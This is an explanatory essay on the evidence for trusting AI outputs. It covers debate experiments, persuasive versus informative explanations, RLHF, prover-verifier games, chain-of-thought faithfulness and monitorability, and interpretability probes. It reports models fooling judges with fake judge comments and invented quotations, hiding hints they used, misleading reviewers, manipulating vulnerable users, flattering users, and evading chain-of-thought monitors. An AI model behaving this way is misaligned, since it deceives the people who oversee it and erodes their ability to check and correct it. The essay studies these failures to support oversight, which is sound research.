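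In all the QuALITY experiments, a judge with enough time could have read the story. The debaters helped by finding the right passages, which is valuable when a document is too long to read. These results are much weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who can see everything relevant but cannot follow it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this with weak AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

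### Judges who can see the whole problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. One copy of a strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and another agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy baseline, the strong model defended its own answer without a critic, so it never had to argue for something it would not have proposed. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

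| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

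Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than just summarising them. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own after receiving a critic's objections. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

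When debate helped, it mostly kept judges from accepting wrong answers. For instance, a critic could name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that one case. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. These gains came from the debaters' ability, not from their access to text hidden from the judge, but they appeared on tasks where a good objection is easy to check.

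Measuring such gains takes questions with known answers, which are hard to get even in mathematics and programming. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, reports that the team dropped several standard question sets because too many of the recorded answers were wrong.

### Recent tests with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 members of the public to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

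This is a modest success. Guessing would give 50%, and the debate group started well below the consultancy group. A final gap of nine points between groups of about a hundred people could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss a case after the debate added nothing.

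These judges lacked background knowledge, and the debaters could assert facts without quoting a source the judge could check. AI judges in the same study often knew the answers already. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether people or AI models make better judges probably depends on the topic and the model.

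Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far style alone can influence human judges. They generated debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. The evidence in the stories stayed the same. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

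Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary rhetoric matters, but good evidence of the effect of a light search for arguments that sway judges. In a real debate both sides would learn such tricks and the effects might partly cancel out, but the judge would still be responding to something other than the truth.

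### Training debaters to win

Debate is supposed to remain reliable even when a model is optimised against the judge, because the judge gets help from a system that is being optimised too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The training used only the judge's verdicts, but the researchers had the correct answers and could tell when the judge was wrong.

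Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. For example, it wrote that problems were flawed and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its answers included such comments.

With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers who lack the correct answers don't know when to stop training.

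The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because its reward came from winning. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge accepted them. Adding a round of rebuttal helped considerably in that setting, but not in Elasky's tests, whose debaters were untrained.

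In another experiment, the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and it improved only slowly. A critic with the same training could learn to classify solutions accurately. Knowing the truth was therefore easier than convincing the judge of it, which is some evidence against the idea that lies are easy to refute.

### What a verdict warrants

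In the bus contract example, the judge has direct evidence about one sentence. The rest of the conclusion depends on Alice having been able and willing to give a better reply if there was one. A verdict in favour of an answer deserves trust to the extent that the opposing side would have found any flaw in the answer and the judge would have recognised it.

Suppose half of a system's answers are wrong. Its opponent finds the flaw in 80% of the wrong ones, and the judge recognises 90% of those flaws but also rejects 5% of the right answers. About 77% of the surviving answers are then right. If the subject is so hard that the judge recognises only half of the flaws the opponent finds, the figure drops to about 61%. A judge who cannot follow even the final point can report only which side sounded better, and Liu's results suggest that side may not be right.

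A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outlined one for the UK AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate and argue that once it is good at debating, it is mostly honest.

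This argument depends on much more than reliable verdicts in the debates that people judge. Training has to bring the agent close to the best possible play, but Guan and Hou's models barely learned, and Kenton's levelled off below the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. The agent also has to try enough different strategies during training, because developers cannot reward an argument it never makes. An agent that deliberately held back its best objections could therefore keep doing so. Finally, honest arguments have to exist in a form that obfuscation cannot imitate, such as the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires.

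The agent must then stay honest during real research, so in the sketch, developers continue the training during deployment. The setting must also tolerate some errors, because the theory guarantees only that honesty wins on average. If 1% of an agent's 10,000 experimental reports are false, other researchers may catch those 100 when later results don't fit them. But if a single false report led the company to release a dangerous system, they would have no such chance to correct the error.

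## AI explanations: informing people versus persuading them

In a debate, an opponent looks for flaws in the answer. Most people who use an AI system have only its answer and its own explanation, and must decide how much weight to give the explanation.

An explanation informs readers if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and merely persuades them if it makes them more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Nobody can tell which it does from how clear or detailed it looks, so researchers have to test it on people, using answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong. The result may depend on the reader, since an expert may spot a false step that a beginner finds convincing.

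Suppose people who read only a system's answers accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations in style A, they accept 85% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. With style B, the figures are 80% and 25%. A reader's verdict is correct if they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts if half the answers are right | Correct verdicts if 90% are right |
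|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Style A | 85% | 55% | 65% | 81% |
| Style B | 80% | 25% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

Style A is persuasive, raising the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 15 points each, so the gap between them stays at 30 points. If half the answers are right, accuracy doesn't change, because readers accept as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones. If 90% are right, accuracy rises from 69% to 81%, although readers tell right from wrong no better than before. Readers who accepted every answer without looking would be correct 90% of the time, so almost anything that makes them accept more answers improves their accuracy. This is why style A even does slightly better than style B here.

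A study that measured only trust would also favour style A. If half the answers are right, people accept 55% of answers when they see no explanation, 70% with style A and 52.5% with style B. Style B would look like a failure, even though it is the only one that helps. To tell informative explanations from persuasive ones, researchers need to report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. This becomes more important as AI systems improve, because wrong answers become rarer and affect the average less.

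### What explanations did to readers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave recommendations, sometimes with explanations. People did better with the system's help than without it, but explanations brought no further improvement over showing how confident the system was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

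Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed studies like this one in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argued that explanations improve decisions only when they make the answer easier to check, and that most don't. Highlighting the words "dark" and "bitter" in a beer review shows what influenced the classifier, but the reader still has to judge the review.

If an AI system picks the left-hand exit of a maze, checking its answer could take as long as solving the maze. If it also draws a line from start to exit, anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. In experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that such explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, which people could check without help.

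Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge factual claims. People were right nearly three-quarters of the time with either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia, well above their score without help, and they worked faster with the explanations. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, they were right only about a third of the time, worse than with no help. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides reduced this effect but did not make them more accurate than the Wikipedia passages did.

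These experiments used systems much weaker than today's, but later ones showed a similar pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people, in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

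In the same year, Valdemar Danry and colleagues published a study of explanations that AI models wrote to mislead people about news headlines. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a false label alone. Logically invalid explanations were less convincing, so readers did notice some faults. However, a deceptive explanation can be logically valid if it starts from a false claim, and readers who don't know the facts can't tell that the claim is false.

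### When an explanation looks like thinking

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often show users these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the steps encourages people to defer to the model. A typical chain might begin with an assumption, reconsider it and then correct it, as a careful person might when thinking aloud. Users may take this as a sign of good judgment, even though some chains do not describe the process that produced the answer.

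The text users read may be even further removed from that process. Some products show only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues suggest that partial explanations can raise confidence because readers imagine the rest. They also cite earlier work in which an explanation with completely random content increased trust.

Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much displayed reasoning affects people's decisions. They do not claim that people will defer to a system just because it resembles a human thinker, since people don't let just anyone calculate a drug dose. People must also believe that the system knows more than they do, which is easy to believe when it is answering a question they could not have answered themselves.

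Lack and colleagues contrast chatbots with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because they can see when the machine stops. But people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out whether the answer was right. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. This goes too far, because the reason for an answer is sometimes what lets a user check it, as with the line through the maze.

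### Persuasion by volume

An explanation's persuasiveness matters most when readers have little chance to check it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

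The human persuaders had plenty of help. The 56 debaters, for example, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued for, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still did better:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
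|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

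The AI lost this lead when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People seemed almost unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of false claims correlated at just 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

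Thirteen averages can't prove that accuracy makes no difference, and the groups differed in other ways. Policy questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiments could not measure how often people accepted a wrong one. Still, the experiments suggest that readers who can't check an explanation's claims should not trust it more because it makes many of them. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, on factual questions, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length had nothing to do with accuracy.

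Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. This fading does little to protect someone who has to approve an answer on the day they read it. In the fourth experiment, people acted immediately by deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

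The AI models in these experiments were instructed to persuade. People who ask for an explanation usually don't give that instruction, but a model may have learned to persuade during training.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes several answers to a question, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot so it more often writes answers that the reward model scores highly.

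A model can gain approval by giving more right answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing. On questions it cannot answer correctly, only the second is possible, so any increase in approval means that people are accepting more wrong answers.

When a model is trained to win reviewers' approval, that approval becomes weaker evidence that its answers are right, as with any check that a system is trained to pass. Developers may not notice, because they see only that approval is rising. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, both before and after training, and reviewers approve 90% of those. If training raises their approval of wrong answers from 40% to 60%, overall approval rises from 65% to 75%.

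In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After the training, they accepted wrong answers about the passages 24.1 percentage points more often and wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The models had not improved at either task, but they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried reviewer would try.

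These figures are well known, but the experiment may not represent ordinary RLHF. In 2025 Micah Carroll and colleagues reviewed the code and reported serious bugs that made the rewards unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. If they are right, the study shows how badly reviewers can misjudge a model trained on a faulty reward, but it gives a poor estimate of how often normal training leads to such misjudgments.

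Other experiments suggest that AI systems can learn to persuade rather than inform. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A test that averaged over all users could easily miss this. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model with no critic learned to fool an AI judge.

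A commercial model has shown a milder form of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the reward that had kept flattery in check.

Training on approval can invalidate the tests described above. An explanation style that was informative when researchers measured it may become merely persuasive after further training, because the model's wrong answers will have changed. Researchers therefore need to repeat the measurement on the trained model and include wrong answers that another model has made as convincing as it can.

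### Training for answers that people can check

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI built such an opponent into training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they used school mathematics problems with known answers to train a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker one could check. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The weaker model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
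2. In a "helpful" role, the stronger model earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. People with little time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, although no human had taken part in it. When Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

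People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The same training produced clear explanations in the helpful role and better deception in the sneaky one, so readers benefit only if developers release the model in its helpful role. A reader who receives a solution from an unknown model cannot be sure that it was trying to help.

Training for legibility also made the helpful model solve fewer problems than the one trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. The rewritten solution may differ from the reasoning that found the answer, but this does no harm if the reader can check every step of the rewritten version.

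Both methods need problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions are sneaky. Developers could train a model on solved problems and hope its explanations stay as honest and clear on unsolved ones, but success on school mathematics is weak evidence that they would. Debate training doesn't need known answers, but the critics in Kenton's experiments also learned to mislead their judge.

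### Maps of the Riemann hypothesis proof

People can also make an explanation trustworthy by connecting its parts to something readers can check. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis offers an unusual chance to do this. According to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expected that mathematicians working together could turn the proof into a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

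One early guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), is an illustrated atlas of the argument. It divides the proof into 14 components and links their steps to 107 definitions and theorems in a fixed version of the Lean code, so the code behind a link cannot change later. It describes the argument in three stages:

- Results from number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The limit applies throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2).
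- If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, these sums would eventually break the limit. So there is no such zero.
- The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero to the left of 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4 and so on, with one to the right. Since there are none on the right, the remaining zeros must lie exactly on the line.

Few readers would notice if an equally fluent summary described a false proof, but the atlas lets them test part of this one. Its makers isolated the claim that the limit on the sums implies the Riemann hypothesis, and two kernels accepted it as a separate theorem. A sceptical reader can compare the Lean statement with the English description and run a kernel on the proof without understanding how the zeros affect the sums.

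The first stage, which contains most of the proof's difficulty, is harder to check in this way. The atlas's makers read the relevant lines of code but separately checked only some of the steps. The kernels that accepted the whole proof also checked this stage, so there is no particular reason to doubt it. But an English sentence about it could still misdescribe the Lean code it links to. The atlas marks which claims a machine has checked and which its makers have checked only by reading the code, so readers know where a description is more likely to be wrong.

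Two other guides combine claims that readers can check with claims they can't. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map that shows each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle readers can click to see the code. A script produced its counts, and anyone can run another script to check them. When a commenter on the forum Hacker News reported that nothing in the proof referred to 204 of the files, the map's author could answer from the code that every file except the final one is imported by at least one other file.

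The map also colours each file by its area of mathematics, but readers should treat these labels with more caution. A classifier predicted them, and its predictions matched a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. The author calls the lists of topics that accompany the labels "a guide, not a census". The labels look as authoritative on the screen as the counts, but their errors are harder to expose and could go unnoticed for years.

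In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tries to measure how widely the proof draws on different fields. His measure is defined exactly, and equals 1 if every step belongs to a single field and N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields. Even so, the result is unreliable if steps are assigned to the wrong fields, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic.

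### When the reader could not have found the answer

A person can check a path through a maze they could never have solved, or use a kernel to check a proof they could never have found. So an explanation can warrant trust even when the reader could not have found the answer, provided it leads them to a check that a wrong answer would probably fail. It is reasonable to believe that the limit on the sums implies the Riemann hypothesis because the kernel accepted the proof, not because of the atlas's prose.

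Checks on an AI system's explanation must cover everything that its answer depends on. Suppose a system recommends a treatment for a patient and supports this with 40 claims, each linked to a published study, but one essential claim is false. A doctor who checks five claims at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Checking all 40 would expose it, but even 40 true claims would not show that the treatment suits the patient, because the system could have left out a study that found a dangerous side effect.

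People must also carry out the checks. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a source. Links that nobody follows can still make an explanation look reliable, so training on human approval would reward a model for adding them whether or not they support its claims. A program could remove this incentive by opening every link during training and rejecting answers whose sources don't support them. The model could still be rewarded for finding sources that the program misreads, so the program would also have to be hard to fool.

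Some explanations contain nothing the reader can check, such as an explanation for a forecast of how a pension reform will turn out in 30 years. Such an explanation should not make an official more confident in the forecast unless experiments have shown that explanations of this kind help similar readers accept fewer wrong answers.

People can still have grounds for trust that don't depend on explanations. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to rely on the device without learning how it works. Shen argues that evidence of how a system behaves is more useful than an explanation of how it works, partly because people would also need a reason to trust the explanation. The patients can observe whether their hearts beat regularly, but the official has no comparable way to test the pension forecast before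 acting on it.

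## Whether a system's stated reasoning and inner workings can be read

An official who cannot test a pension forecast may still learn something from how the AI system produced it. If the system's chain of thought includes "The minister wants a low figure, so I'll leave out early retirement," the official has good reason to distrust the forecast, even without understanding the economics. Researchers look for such signs in the text a system writes while it works and in the numerical activity inside its network.

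At best, these signs show whether a system is trying to answer truthfully. It may try and still be wrong, so this ground is most useful when people already have reason to think the system can answer the question.

### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer, and plausible if it seems like good reasoning to a reader. A student who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out a correct derivation has given a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. If the student instead admitted to copying, that explanation would be faithful, but it wouldn't persuade anyone that the answer was right.

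Nobody can simply compare a chain of thought with a model's true reasoning, because the true reasoning is what people cannot follow. Researchers instead plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe one version of this test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say A.
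2. Ask again, but begin with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model now answers C, conclude that the hint changed its answer. Otherwise, leave the question out.
4. Check whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models often followed such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried it on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

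The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models often invented justifications for these answers. Young reports that the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, so training had taught them to use the hints but not to disclose doing so. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

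Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training than on size. The low rates reported in 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. Comparing rates across studies is risky, though, because Young's results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when the same responses were classified in three different ways.

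A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. Answers are much shorter than chains of thought, though, so brevity may explain some of the difference. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, so it may omit the hint and still describe real steps. To test this, they had small models answer the same questions many times. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. But more attempts hardly helped when the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. In another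 test, they substituted three dots for chains that omitted the hint. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so those chains had contributed to them.

A chain of thought's omission of a hint doesn't prove that the rest of it is invented. But someone deciding whether to believe an answer usually reads only one chain of thought and needs to know what tipped the decision. If a system recommends a drug mainly because an advertisement praised it, a list of the drug's real benefits would mislead a doctor even if the system had considered them all.

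### Monitoring chains of thought

A chain of thought can be useful without being a complete record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several competing AI companies and other organisations, recommended using automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag suspicious ones. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks had often written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

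Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this habit may not last. The second is that information in a transformer moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can return to the bottom only as text that the model writes and then reads. Suppose a network has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before and uses at least one layer. The model then has to write something down at least nine times. Because it learned from human writing, it will probably use words in their usual senses.

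The chain of thought is also informative when developers train a model by rewarding only its final answers, because it then has to help the model reach a good answer but doesn't have to look innocent. If developers also reward chains that look innocent, the model can earn the reward either by giving up a bad plan or by no longer writing it down. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers can also reward such chains indirectly, for example if the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning.

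For a time the evidence was encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained everything they would need to reach the answer themselves. Leading models scored well on both, although the measure was not designed for models trying to evade a monitor.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that models would find it hard to disguise their reasoning. Researchers had told them, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of chains of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

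Six months later, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and better able to control its chain of thought. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it usually does. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

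Astra reportedly uses a "looped" transformer, which can send information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing anything. This design weakens the argument that long reasoning has to appear as text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Models that are better at predicting text can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. The March study found that one kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so the effect probably depends on how developers do the training.

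*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported in December that many of the properties AISI relies on to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives an example from the AISI research. Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model in the comparison managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads chains of thought may therefore miss all of the reasoning behind the solution to a problem that would take the student 20 minutes.

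Showing a monitor more text can even make it miss more violations. Exame describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why or give the number of records. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified, much as fluent explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers. In other experiments, though, reading the chain of thought exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

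### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model. As it processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is being deceptive.

To build a deception probe, researchers record activations while a model follows instructions to be honest or dishonest, then fit a formula that separates the two groups. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports reproducing one such probe, which reads layer 22 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios.

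Such a probe could still produce mostly false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 responses are deceptive, it will catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 999 others, so only 8% of its alarms will be real. It may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples, such as an instruction to play a dishonest character.

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Suppose they ask a model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and suspect that it first identifies the country as France. If they replace the internal pattern for France with the one for Italy and the model answers "Rome", the France pattern probably helped to produce the original answer. They can repeat this for other patterns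 to trace a circuit, a set of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is inclined to say, either immediately or later. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose a layer and calculate how a tiny change in its activations would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point.
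2. Average these effects over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
3. To read a particular set of activations h, multiply it by J, then use the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for every word or word fragment it knows.
4. List the words with the highest scores.

When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the model's output. They also tried the lens on models that had learned to misbehave, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one inclined to write malicious code. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model had recognised the test. Suppressing these patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown.

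That last result is the most useful for questions of trust because it shows that the patterns affected what the model did. A word alone is more ambiguous. "Trick" might appear because a model is planning a trick or because it has noticed one in the code it is reading.

The lens also cannot read most of the patterns in a model's activations. It works mainly for concepts that match a single word or word fragment, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. When the researchers suppressed the patterns it can read, models still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, though they struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens could therefore miss an influence that works through automatic processing, or a concept for which humans have no word.

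### When a search finds nothing

Finding a hidden plan can confirm a suspicion, but finding nothing clears a system only as far as the search was complete. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a system is hiding a harmful aim, and their search gives a false alarm 1% of the time:

| Share of hidden aims the search would find | Chance of a hidden aim after an alarm | Chance of a hidden aim after no alarm |
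|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 60% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

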